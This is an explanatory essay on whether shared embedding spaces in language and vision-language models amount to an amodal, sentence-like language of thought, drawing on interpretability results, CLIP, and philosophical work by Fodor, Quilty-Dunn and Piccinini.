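# Do shared embedding spaces in neural networks amount to an amodal language of thought?

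## What shared embedding spaces and a language of thought are

A neural network such as a large language model converts each word, image patch or stretch of sound it receives into a vector, a list of numbers it can compute with. The space of all these vectors is the network's embedding space, where distance and direction can carry meaning. In many trained networks, inputs with the same meaning get similar vectors even when one is in English and the other in Chinese, or one is a sentence and the other a photograph. Some researchers describe such a shared space as a "language of thought", a term from philosophy for an inner system of representation, built like a language, in which thinking takes place.

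The claim at issue comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (27 March 2025), which says that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes thinks in a conceptual space common to several languages, "suggesting it has a kind of universal 'language of thought.'" Anthropic asked the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages and found the same internal features active each time. A feature is a direction in the network's vectors that stands for one recognisable thing. Anthropic described the result as "a shared abstract space where meanings exist and where thinking can happen" before translation into a particular language. It also warned that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it reveals may be artefacts of the tools.

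A shared embedding space can give meanings positions without containing anything like a sentence, and positions alone are not enough for a language of thought.

### From tokens to hidden states

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the dominant design for language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how they work. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each. These initial vectors don't depend on context, so the token "it" gets the same numbers in every sentence. The network's layers then use context to revise the vectors. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector at "it" has to take up information from "class". The layers do this through attention, which computes a weighted combination of information from the other positions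 for each position, with larger weights where the context makes them more relevant.

The vector that a network holds for one input position at one layer is a hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the arithmetic, which is mostly addition. If h₄ is the hidden state after layer 4, then

h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + f₅

where a₅ is the contribution of layer 5's attention part and f₅ that of its feed-forward part, a small network that works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the common name for this running sum, the residual stream. Since every layer adds to the same sum, hidden states at all depths have the same number of entries, and one can compare them directly. After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix that yields one score for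 each token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, so that the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. When a Chinese sentence and its English translation have similar hidden states, the similarity is a by-product of learning to predict text, since the training objective doesn't require it.

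### Three kinds of shared space

The middle layers of a multilingual language model are the case closest to Anthropic's claim. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a single model handles several languages, code, arithmetic, images and sound in a common space, rather than in a separate subspace for each type of data. On this hypothesis, the early layers map an input from its surface form into the common space, the middle layers compute there, and the last layers convert the result into the language or notation that the output requires. The paper calls this space a semantic hub, after a neuroscience theory that a region of the anterior temporal lobe integrates information from sight, hearing and the other senses.

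Raw similarity between vectors with thousands of entries is hard to interpret, so their basic test is a comparison. It checks whether the hidden state for a Chinese sentence is closer to the hidden state for its English translation than to that of an unrelated English sentence. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On 5,260 professionally translated sentence pairs, the translations came out closer, most clearly in the middle layers. However, the test is fairly easy to pass, because two hidden states can pass it by agreeing along a few directions while differing along many others.

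Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, usually get their shared space by joining two networks. An image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors. A small trained component, the adapter (other names are projector and connector), converts these into vectors of the width that the language model accepts. The language model then processes them in one sequence with the tokens of the question. In LLaVA, an early model of this kind, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single matrix W as the adapter:

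H = W · Z

Here Z holds the features from the image encoder and H the resulting "visual tokens". They first froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only W, on about 595,000 images with captions, by having the language model predict each caption. They then trained the language model's weights as well, on image tasks. Google's Gemma 3 follows the same plan, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists its sizes. The encoder divides an 896 by 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches, averaging reduces these to 256 vectors, and a linear projection converts the vectors to the language model's width.

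A surprisingly small adapter is enough to connect an image encoder to a language model. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for all nine pairings of three image encoders with three language models, leaving every other weight frozen. The resulting systems wrote passable captions, averaging 6.0 on a ten-point scale. Systems whose encoder had learned from images paired with text averaged 6.8, while those built on DINOv2, which was originally trained without text, averaged 4.4. So prior training with text helps, but some of the match between vision and language does not depend on it. Even at the language model's input, the adapted image vectors most resembled the hidden states that text reaches only in the middle layers, roughly layers 8 to 16. The adapter seems to map images directly into the region where the multilingual hub also lies.

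This does not prove that there is a common code, because the adapter is itself a translation step, and the need for one suggests that the two networks started out with different coordinates. Similarity between image and text states after the adapter also calls for caution. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took 13 vision-language models and replaced the adapter's output with random noise of the same magnitude. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, yet four standard measures of similarity between image and text states did not consistently distinguish the noise from the real image. Wang et al. traced the effect to the weights that both streams pass through, which push almost any input toward the same few dominant directions. Image and text states can therefore look alike because they passed through the same weights, even if they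 represent different things.

Some newer models drop the adapter. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) calls the adapter design "late fusion" and contrasts it with "early fusion", in which one transformer takes tokens of every input type from the start. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, kept an image encoder but replaced its continuous output with entries from finite codebooks, so that images, like text, enter the model as discrete symbols. With enough codebooks, their model matched the performance of continuous image vectors on tests of image understanding. Such a network looks up a vector for each codebook entry, as it does for each word, and from there on its hidden states are as continuous as any other transformer's, so its discrete inputs don't imply that it thinks in symbols.

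CLIP is the case in which engineers set out to build a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder side by side on 400 million images with their accompanying text. The two encoders have separate weights. Each ends in a linear projection into a common space, where a whole image or a whole caption becomes one vector, of 512 or 768 numbers in the two versions that *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) describes. Training proceeds in batches of N matching pairs:

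1. The encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, and the program scales each to length 1.
2. It computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which gives an N × N table.
3. The N entries on the diagonal belong to the true pairs. Training raises these and lowers the other N² − N.

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared the true pairs with more than a billion false ones. The finished model can classify a picture with no further training. The user embeds the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the name whose vector is nearest to the picture's.

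CLIP is trained to place matching pictures and captions close together, so its shared space cannot show that networks develop a common code without being trained to. The training objective only requires a picture to be closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The two vectors don't have to be identical, and neither needs to have parts that correspond to the things in the scene.

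### Fodor's language of thought

William of Ockham worked out a version of the language of thought hypothesis in the fourteenth century, and Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975) revived the idea for cognitive science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, to believe that whales are mammals is to stand in a certain relation to an inner sentence with that meaning, and thinking is a causal sequence of such sentences. Their language, called Mentalese, is distinct from natural languages such as English. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares it to the machine language of a computer or to the formal languages of logic.

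Mentalese is compositional, which means that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its constituents and on how they combine. Fodor meant "constituent" literally, so when a complex inner sentence occurs in someone's head, its constituents occur there too, as parts. The inner sentence of someone who intends to do P and Q contains the same symbol for P as the inner sentence of someone who intends to do only P. The mental state itself must have these parts, so being about something complex is not enough.

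This kind of structure matters because mental operations can use it. On Fodor's account, for example, a mechanical operation gets from "P and Q" to "P" by detaching the first half of the inner sentence. The operation responds to the sentence's form, so it works for any P and any Q. Some philosophers object that the meaning of "and" must also influence the process, but they can still accept the structured symbols. The same structure would explain systematicity, the link between abilities that lets anyone who can think that John loves Mary also think that Mary loves John. Both thoughts use the same inner words in a different arrangement.

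In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this argument against the neural networks of their day. They argued that if thought is systematic because it has constituents, a network without constituents offers no comparable explanation. They were criticizing the proposal that networks should replace symbolic models of the mind. But a network might instead implement a symbolic system, much as circuits implement a program, and then the sentences of a language of thought would be real at a higher level of description. So the fact that a transformer works on vectors does not settle whether it has a language of thought, although the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists vector representations among the alternatives to one. Recent defenders of the hypothesis use a more detailed standard, a cluster of six properties that includes separate constituents and logical operators.

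### Content and format

Much of the dispute depends on the distinction between a representation's content, which is what it is about, and its format, which is how it carries that content. The phrase "a red dog" and a picture of a red dog can have the same content in different formats. The phrase is discursive, meaning that it is made of separate constituents in grammatical roles, so one can remove "red" and leave "a dog". The picture is iconic, meaning that the relations among its parts mirror relations among the parts of the dog. The same part of the picture shows both the dog's colour and its shape, so the colour can't be removed the way the word can. In an analog format, a magnitude varies with the quantity it represents, as the height of the column in a thermometer varies with temperature.

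Format matters because it limits what a system can do with a representation. Negating a sentence or joining two sentences with "or" produces another sentence, but the same operations on maps do not produce another map. It is therefore hard to explain beliefs such as "if the tenor does not sing, the concert is off" if thought consists only of images or maps. Many cognitive scientists accept that one mind can use several formats, and Fodor himself suggested that mental images exist alongside Mentalese.

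Hub results like the one Wu and colleagues report mainly show that inputs with the same content get similar vectors. This makes the hidden states language-neutral, at least to a degree, but it doesn't make them linguistic. Similarly, a map without place names serves readers of English and Chinese equally well without being a language.

### One common code or aligned coordinates

A shared space has two rival interpretations. The first is that the network has a single common code, so after the early layers it represents a Chinese sentence, an English sentence and perhaps a picture in the same medium, and the same later components use them all in the same way. The second is that the codes stay distinct and the network or the researcher has an alignment, which is a correspondence between two spaces that preserves some of the relations within them. The difference is easy to miss because many measurements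 give the same result in both cases.

Suppose, for example, that one network encodes pictures of four things as pairs of numbers, and another encodes their names the same way. In the first space, the first number is positive for animals and negative for artefacts, and the second is positive for large things and negative for small ones. The second space is the first rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, so each point (x, y) becomes (−y, x). A component built for the first space uses only the first number, and outputs "animal" if it is positive and "artefact" if it is negative.

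| Concept | First space | Second space | Component's output on the first space | Component's output on the second space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (4, −3) | (3, 4) | animal | animal |
| horse | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | animal | artefact |
| spoon | (−4, −3) | (3, −4) | artefact | animal |
| truck | (−4, 3) | (−3, −4) | artefact | artefact |

Every pair is the same distance apart in both spaces. Mouse and horse are 6 apart, mouse and spoon 8, and mouse and truck 10. The angles are also the same, so any method that compares only the relations within one space to the relations within the other will score the two spaces as identical.

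The component still fails on the second space. It labels the horse an artefact and the spoon an animal because the number it reads now varies with size, and it gets the mouse and the truck right only by luck. Undoing the rotation, by mapping each (x, y) to (y, −x), returns the horse from (−3, 4) to (4, 3) and makes all four answers correct. Comparing vectors directly across the two spaces is also misleading. The cosine similarity between "mouse" in the first space and "mouse" in the second is 0, but between "mouse" in the first and "spoon" in the second it is 0.96.

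One could also leave the second space unchanged and rebuild the component to read the second number without flipping its sign. The same holds for whole transformers. According to a review of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The numbers in a code therefore matter only in relation to the components that use them. Within a single network, a given layer applies the same weights to every input. If one component gives correct results on both Chinese and English hidden states, the two must agree along the directions that component reads. If the network relies on separate components for each language, or on a step equivalent to the rotation, the codes are merely aligned. A real network may do both, with the codes agreeing along some directions and being handled separately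 along the rest. Experiments that move a hidden state from one run into another and examine how the later layers process it therefore give more direct evidence for choosing between the readings than similarity scores do.

But even a perfectly shared code might not be a language. Once the rotation is undone, the four concepts in the example share one code, but that code consists only of positions. It can place the mouse and the horse, but it can't record that the horse chased the mouse rather than the reverse. Whether shared embedding spaces amount to an amodal language of thought therefore depends both on whether the code is shared across languages and types of input and on whether it is sentence-like. A network could meet one condition without the other, for example by having a single code with the format of a map, or a separate sentence-like code for each language.

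## What a shared space would need in order to be a language of thought

Experiments can show which vectors a network produces and how altering them changes what the network does. They can't show on their own whether those vectors form a language of thought, because that also depends on what a language of thought is. Philosophical arguments about that question determine which findings would support the hypothesis and show that some findings only seem to, though they provide no evidence about any particular network.

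### Six properties of sentence-like thought

Recent defenders of the language-of-thought hypothesis use as their standard the six properties set out in *The Best Game in Town*, by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum. The paper defends the hypothesis for human and animal minds, using evidence from vision, infant reasoning and social psychology, and treats deep neural networks mostly as a rival. The six properties can still guide research on networks, once researchers work out what each would look like in a vector space.

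On their account, a language of thought has discrete constituents, with separate parts for an individual and for each of its features. For example, deleting "square" from "That is a pink square object" leaves every other word in place. In a vector space, a constituent could be a vector that the network adds to others. If pink is (3, 0) and square is (0, 2), their sum (3, 2) represents a pink square, and subtracting (3, 0) leaves only the square. But a network could also give pink squares a vector with no fixed relation to its vectors for pink circles or blue squares. That vector would still represent pink squares, and a researcher could train a program to recognise it, but it would have no separate part for pink or square that could be removed. Transformers hold one hidden state per input position, so they could also keep different constituents at different positions. CLIP reduces a whole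 caption to one vector, so it would have to fit all the constituents into that vector.

A sentence needs more than separate parts. If a network represented "John loves Mary" by adding one vector for each word, "Mary loves John" would have the same sum. Suppose instead that the first two entries of a vector stand for whoever loves and the last two for whoever is loved. If John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), and we leave out the verb, the two thoughts become (1, 2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1, 2). John is the same pair of numbers in either role, and each role keeps its place whoever fills it, a property called role-filler independence. It would fail if John's numbers as lover changed with the person he loves. A representation with discrete parts can still fail in this way, since "green" might be one concept in "green apple" and another in "green pen". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also argue that networks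 lose the property when they bind fillers to roles by tensor products, a way of multiplying vectors.

A sentence such as "Mary is tall" applies a predicate to an argument, and the result is true or false. The phrase "tall Mary" has much the same parts but isn't true or false. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for predicate-argument structure in the representation itself, because even the simplest neural network could express a proposition without it. One unit could represent that John smokes by being active when he does, with no part for John and no part for smoking. For the same reason, a program that reliably reads "John smokes" off a hidden state doesn't establish that the state has predicate-argument structure. Stronger evidence would come from replacing the part for John with the part for Mary and finding that the network then answers questions as if Mary smokes.

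Logical operators are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" that combine with other symbols. An operation that infers "B" from "A or B" and "not A" need not depend on what A and B are about, and it would work even if A and B were maps. The negation symbol has to be the same whatever it negates. Adding vectors is not enough here either, because if n, p and q are the vectors for "not" and for two statements P and Q, then n + p + q is the same for "P and not Q" as for "Q and not P". A network with a negation operator would need to mark which statement is negated, even for statements that never came up in training.

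The fifth property, inferential promiscuity, means that a representation is automatically available for inference, without help from natural language. *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought* (Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues, 2022) stresses inferences that cross subject areas. If a hidden state encodes that a bottle is empty, the network should be able to use that information both to count empty bottles and to plan a trip to the shop. The condition about natural language is hard to apply to language models because they learn from text. The nearest equivalent is an inference that the network completes in its hidden states before it produces any text.

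The rules of inference can stay implicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program encodes that advice. Defenders of the language of thought reply that only the representations a thinker consults have to be explicit. So a network could infer B from "A or B" and "not A" without a vector for the rule, but it would need representations of the premises. The chess example also shows that an accurate description of what a system tends to do may not correspond to any sentence inside it.

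The last property is abstract content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general without specifying a shape or a colour, whereas a picture of a bottle has to show some shape. In a network, the counterpart is a direction that is active for bottles of every kind, whether in a photograph or a Chinese sentence. Most of the evidence for hubs concerns this property. But abstract content only makes a language of thought more likely and doesn't prove there is one. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect the two to go together, but they accept that a mind could have a separate language of thought for each sense, each with its own symbols and grammar.

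### A cluster that comes in degrees

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think that many, and perhaps all, of the six properties are unnecessary for a language of thought, and that other formats may share some of them. They treat each property as a scale on which a format can be more or less language-like. They make the empirical claim that the properties cluster, so finding some of them in a system makes the others more likely. Mandelbaum and colleagues suggest that perception may have predicates and roles but few or no logical operators.

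How far the clustering carries over to networks is uncertain. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest that the properties evolved together because each makes abstract thought more expressive. A language model has no such evolutionary history, but it learns from text, which has all six properties, and this might produce the same cluster. Until someone confirms this conjecture, abstract content in a network is weak evidence that the network also has logical operators.

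Two systems can also have all six properties but use different basic symbols or grammars, as Mandelbaum and colleagues point out. Finding the properties in how a network processes English and in how it processes Chinese would therefore not show that it uses one language of thought for both.

Earlier debates centred on compositionality, the dependence of a whole's meaning on its parts and their arrangement. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues still consider it necessary for a language of thought, but they agree with the philosopher Elisabeth Camp that it isn't sufficient, because maps have it too. A town map's meaning depends on which markers it contains and where they are. Maps also support something like systematicity, since anyone who can draw the church north of the pub can also draw the pub north of the church. Yet a map lacks full role-filler independence. Moving a tree marker to say something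 new about the tree also changes the tree's distance from every other marker, whereas "John" doesn't change when it moves from subject to object. Philosophers dispute whether maps contain predicates at all.

The sum of pink and square above is compositional in the same thin sense, because the whole depends on its parts and on addition. Many findings that a phrase's vector is close to the sum of its words' vectors would therefore fit a map as well as a language.

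Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, thinks the standard is too weak, because even a system with all six properties might not be language-like. He requires at least that some constituents play the roles of subjects and predicates, that they combine into the equivalent of simple sentences, and that those combine into the equivalent of complex ones. He illustrates the problem with an experiment in which a reward goes into one of two cups behind a screen. After seeing that one cup is empty, people and some animals choose the other without looking inside. Defenders of the language of thought take this as evidence for "or" and "not" in thought. Piccinini replies that even fairly simple neural networks can perform operations equivalent to "or" and "not" with no symbol for either.

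His objection is strongest against evidence from behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues usually require the predicate and the operator to be parts of the representation and to keep their identity from one thought to the next. With that requirement, their list comes close to his minimum. Research on networks therefore has to find the operator inside the network, not just show that the network can solve logic puzzles.

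### Pictures, sentences and vectors

Fodor distinguished pictures from sentences by how they divide into parts. Every part of a picture represents part of what the whole picture represents, so one can cut a photograph of a horse along any line and each piece will show some of the scene. A sentence has only certain correct divisions, because a constituent must have a meaning of its own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In "the dog barked and the cat fled", "the cat fled" is a constituent, but "barked and the" is not. Haimovici (2018), in *The Modal—Amodal Distinction in the Debate on Conceptual Format*, uses Fodor's term "canonical decomposition" for this division into constituents, which pictures lack because they have only parts.

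Vectors fit neither description easily. Half the entries of a CLIP vector need not represent half of the photograph, so the vector fails the picture principle. But it may also lack the canonical decomposition that a sentence has. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list vectors in similarity spaces as a separate possible format, alongside maps, images and analog magnitudes. A hub that isn't picture-like could therefore have any of several formats.

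A more general account of iconic format applies to vectors directly. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, connect it with what machine learning calls equivariance. Let r(x) be the network's vector for an input x, and let T be a change to the input, such as moving the pictured horse to the right. The representation is equivariant if

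r(Tx) = M · r(x)

where M is one fixed transformation that works for every x. The relation between the two inputs then reappears as a relation between their vectors. A representation is invariant if the change makes no difference at all:

r(Tx) = r(x)

The same two equations distinguish a common code from aligned coordinates. Let T be translation from English into Chinese. A common code is invariant under T, because a sentence and its translation get the same vector. If the English and Chinese spaces differ by a fixed rotation, the code is equivariant, and M is the rotation. A representation can be invariant to one change and equivariant to another. For example, a hidden state could be the same whether a horse is described in English or Chinese, but vary smoothly with the horse's described position. It would then be both language-neutral and iconic.

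### Whether use determines format

The argument so far has assumed that a vector's format depends on how the vector is built. On another view, it depends on the operations that use the vector. Baker and colleagues note that claims about a usable format always assume something about the system that uses it. The retina's output, for instance, contains enough information to identify an object, but only a complex decoder, such as the rest of the visual system, can extract it. An encrypted file represents its original text only for someone with the key. They add that the operations proposed in language-of-thought theories can use only representations that follow particular syntactic rules.

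Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" as the vector (1, 2, 3, 1), and a later component copies out the first two entries to answer "Who loves?" and the last two to answer "Who is loved?" A second network produces the same vectors, but its only later component measures how far the whole vector is from various stored vectors. If the structure of the vehicle alone fixes format, the vectors are equally sentence-like in both networks. This seems wrong, because the second network uses the vector only as a position in a space and makes no use of the roles.

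But use alone isn't enough either. A third network could assign each thought an arbitrary vector and look up the right answers to both questions in a table. For the thoughts in its table, it would behave just like the network that copies out entries, although its vectors have no parts for John or Mary. The psychologist John Anderson proved a general result of this kind in 1978. As Haimovici explains, given any representation and the process that uses it, one can construct a different representation and a compensating process that together produce the same behaviour.

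The most defensible position is that a format consists of structure in the vehicle together with operations that exploit it. Fodor's theory requires both, since its inner sentences have literal parts and its mental operations respond to them. This position also makes the question easier to answer for networks than for brains. Anderson's result is about what we can infer from behaviour, but a researcher with access to a network's weights can record every hidden state, replace part of one and follow the effect through the later layers. The researcher could also identify the network with the table by testing it on a pair of lovers missing from the table, because it would fail.

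In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, similarity comparisons between two systems are evidence only about whether information is in a usable format. Showing that a system uses the information takes an intervention such as "stitching", in which researchers feed one network's internal states into the later layers of another and check whether the combined network still performs well. Even a successful intervention can leave the format uncertain. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a frog's optic tectum responds to moving dark spots and drives the strike at prey, but they still debate the format and content of what it represents.

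### What "amodal" means

The other half of the claim is that the language of thought is amodal. Researchers who study human concepts have offered three criteria for "amodal," and Haimovici finds problems with all of them.

The simplest criterion counts a representation as amodal if it responds alike to sight, sound and other inputs. This doesn't distinguish amodal representations from multimodal ones, which combine the formats of several senses. Researchers often confuse the two. In an informal survey reported by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, researchers who used the word "amodal" turned out to mean "multimodal". The criterion also makes nearly every concept amodal, because hearing or reading the concept's name is one more kind of input. If we instead count anything that responds to the senses as modal, every concept is modal, since all information arrives through the senses.

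Under another criterion, a representation is modal if it keeps the structure of the perceptual states that gave rise to it. This is better than requiring its structure to mirror the thing it represents, since the states of an analog computer do that without being perceptual. For Haimovici, this criterion leads to the criterion of neural location, because the usual explanation for the shared structure is that thinking about something reactivates the brain systems used to perceive it.

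The location criterion counts a representation as modal if it belongs to the systems for perception and action. This is hard to apply because, beyond clear cases such as the primary visual cortex, those systems have no principled boundary. It also requires knowing which of the active areas hold the concept and which merely assist. In semantic dementia, damage to the anterior temporal lobe impairs concepts across all the senses, and some researchers conclude that amodal concepts reside there. Others reply that the area only coordinates knowledge held in perceptual systems. When brain scans show activity in perceptual areas, defenders of amodal concepts similarly reply that the mind sometimes delegates tasks to those areas. Neither reply is convincing without an independent reason to call one set of areas auxiliary.

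The criteria can also conflict. The rough sense of number that people share with many animals is amodal if judged by its inputs, because it works on both dots and tones. But it is modal if judged by its resemblance to perceptual states, because its code is analog.

In a hub, a photograph and its caption have similar hidden states. This similarity satisfies the input criterion, which makes the network modality-neutral, but it doesn't show what format the hidden states have. If the photograph's hidden state preserves the layout of the image patches, it still has a visual format, however similar it is to the caption's hidden state. The format might also be that of text. Krojer and colleagues found that adapters place images among the hidden states that text reaches in the middle layers. The middle layers might use an amodal code, but the adapter could equally be translating pictures into a code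 built for text.

Location is easier to establish in some networks than in brains. In a vision-language model with an adapter, the engineers know exactly where the image encoder ends. Models that process all types of input in one transformer from the start have no such boundary, so it is hard to say which parts are perceptual, as it is in brains.

### Two separate questions

Whether a code is amodal and whether it is discursive are independent questions, even though writers on the language of thought often join them. Mandelbaum and colleagues, for instance, describe it as "an amodal code with a language-like structure". Piccinini points out that language itself can appear in the format of several senses, as speech, writing or Braille, and that brains can have amodal representations that aren't language-like. He also allows that the difference between modal and amodal may be a matter of degree.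 All four combinations are possible:

| | Format of one input type | Amodal format |
|---|---|---|
| **Discursive** | Inner speech in the sounds of English. In a network: a sentence-like code that serves only English text | Fodor's Mentalese. In a network: one sentence-like code that serves text, images and sound |
| **Not discursive** | A visual image. In a network: image features that keep the layout of the patches | A mental map of a room that one could learn by sight or by touch. In a network: a space that places concepts only by their similarity |

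An amodal language of thought belongs in the top-right cell. Evidence that inputs of different types share vectors favours the right-hand column over the left, subject to the doubts about text raised above, but it can't favour the top row over the bottom. Evidence of grammatical structure bears on the row but not the column, since a model could represent the grammar of English in a code it uses for nothing else.

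### Classical and Nonclassical versions

The hypothesis also varies in how much it requires of the machinery. Piccinini distinguishes four versions:

- **Representational:** some cognitive states represent things in a language-like way.
- **Computational:** in addition, the system processes those states by computation.
- **Classical:** in addition to both, the representations and computations are digital.
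- **Nonclassical:** the representations are language-like and the system computes over them, but neither they nor the computations are digital.

In the strict sense used here, a digit is a discrete state that belongs to one of finitely many types. A digital system must reliably tell the types apart and string digits together in a definite order. Letters on a screen qualify as digits, but cursive handwriting doesn't, even though it can record the same sentences. So a representation can be language-like without being digital. The weakest form of the Classical version requires only digital computing, a stronger one adds memory that is separate from the processors, and the strongest adds stored programs.

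Piccinini argues that neuroscience rules out all of these for brains. Nerve impulses are all-or-none, which once made neurons look digital, but they affect the rest of the brain through their rate and timing, which vary continuously. Brains also lack the precise clocks that digital machines use to synchronize their parts. The same groups of neurons store information, process it and learn, whereas a computer fetches data from addresses in a separate memory.

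A modest Nonclassical version of the language of thought hypothesis remains defensible. People understand and produce sentences, many report an inner voice, and thoughts can involve features such as tense and grammatical person that have no known counterpart outside language. This suggests that some brain states mirror part of the structure of language. According to Piccinini, these states use the same graded medium that the brain uses for everything else and require no Mentalese distinct from natural languages.

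Defenders of the Classical version can answer, as two anonymous readers of Piccinini's paper suggested, that the graded activity of many neurons might implement a digital machine at a higher level, much as one kind of computer can simulate another. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a similar point about the neural networks of the 1980s. Piccinini replies that a virtual machine needs digital memory, addresses and control systems underneath, and that brains lack these. His reply assumes that the higher-level machine has to work like software on an ordinary computer, but the readers suggested only that large populations of neurons might settle into states that map cleanly onto discrete symbols.

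Against the broader suggestion, Piccinini argues that producing digital states from a graded medium takes a great deal of exact engineering, and that nobody has found signs of it in the brain. One reader objected that neuroscience might have missed them. Standard neuroscientific methods failed to recover the organisation of the MOS 6502, a microprocessor whose design was fully known to the researchers who applied them. Piccinini answers that another team did reverse-engineer the chip by working at the level of transistors. The burden of proof seems to fall on those who believe in a hidden digital level, but the first study shows that coarse methods can miss one that exists.

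### Which version a neural network could satisfy

The case against Classical thought in brains doesn't transfer directly to artificial networks, because a transformer runs on digital chips with clocks and addressed memory, and its input and output are strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary. But these features don't give it a Classical language of thought. The digits stored on the chips encode the entries of vectors, and the chips multiply and add these numbers whether or not they stand for anything like a word.

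Piccinini classifies large language models as Nonclassical for four reasons: they encode information as continuous values, process it with operations such as matrix multiplication and attention, compress many kinds of statistical pattern instead of encoding syntax explicitly, and learn by association instead of by testing hypotheses. These reasons differ in strength. The first two follow from the models' design. For the third, researchers have to examine the hidden states to find out whether they encode syntax explicitly. The fourth is weaker because the way a network learns doesn't determine the format it ends up with.

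A network could still satisfy the Classical version if training sorted its hidden states into a finite set of well-separated groups, and its later layers responded only to which group each state belonged to and to the order of the groups. The network would then implement the higher-level digital machine that defenders imagine in the brain. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering already uses discrete, ordered symbols, but these are English or Chinese words and lie outside the shared embedding space.

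The Nonclassical version is the more realistic candidate. Everything a transformer does is computation, so a network that satisfies the Representational version also satisfies the Computational one, and the remaining question is whether its hidden states are language-like. Piccinini thinks that large language models support both versions to the extent that their states mirror linguistic structure. This standard is weaker than what Anthropic's phrase suggests, because a model whose hidden states mirrored English grammar whenever it processed English would meet it without having a universal code, let alone an amodal one.

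### Six tests

The experiments therefore have to establish more than similarity. These are the main things to look for, and a network may have each of them to some degree:

1. **Same vectors.** Inputs with the same meaning get nearly the same hidden state in different languages and input types, without a researcher first rotating one space to fit another.
2. **Same users of those vectors.** The same later components process the hidden state whatever the input was. One can move a state from a Chinese run into an English one, or from an image to a text, and the network continues correctly.
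3. **Separable parts.** One can remove or replace the part for "pink" and leave the part for "square" intact, both in the vector and in what the network does with it.
4. **Stable roles.** "John" has the same representation as lover and as beloved, and each role works the same way for any filler, including combinations absent from training.
5. **Logical operators.** One and the same representation of "not" or "or" applies to any statement, with some marking of what it covers, and later components respond to it.
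6. **Use in any inference.** Information that arrives in one language or input type is available for reasoning about any subject, within the hidden states and without a separate mechanism for each task.

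## Evidence from comparing similarity structure across models and modalities

Two networks can use different coordinates and still place the same things close together. Researchers test for this by giving the networks matched inputs, such as photographs for a vision model and their captions for a language model. For each item, they list its nearest neighbors in each network and measure how much the two lists overlap. Researchers used this method to argue that neural networks converge on one representation of the world, a claim that several groups revised in 2026.

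### Comparing lists of neighbours

The usual score is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Take n matched items, and let A(i) and B(i) be the sets of the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two networks. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Suppose that a vision model places five things along a line, with the wolf at 0, the dog at 1, the cat at 3, the sofa at 7 and the truck at 12. A language model puts the wolf at 0, the dog at 4, the cat at 5, the sofa at 7 and the truck at 12, perhaps because texts often mention pets together with furniture. With k = 2, the lists are:

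| Item | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, sofa | 1 |
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, sofa | 1 |
| sofa | cat, truck | cat, dog | 1 |
| truck | sofa, cat | sofa, cat | 2 |

The networks share 7 of 10 neighbours, an overlap of 0.7. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here, so 0.7 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the chance level is only about 0.01.

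The score depends on which items are neighbours, not on how near they are. Doubling every distance in one network would not change the score, nor would rotating the whole space, as in the earlier example.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) uses this score to argue that networks are converging. It first compares 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar neighbour lists, while weak models differed more from one another. It then compares vision models with language models on images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbour lists tended to match those of the vision models.

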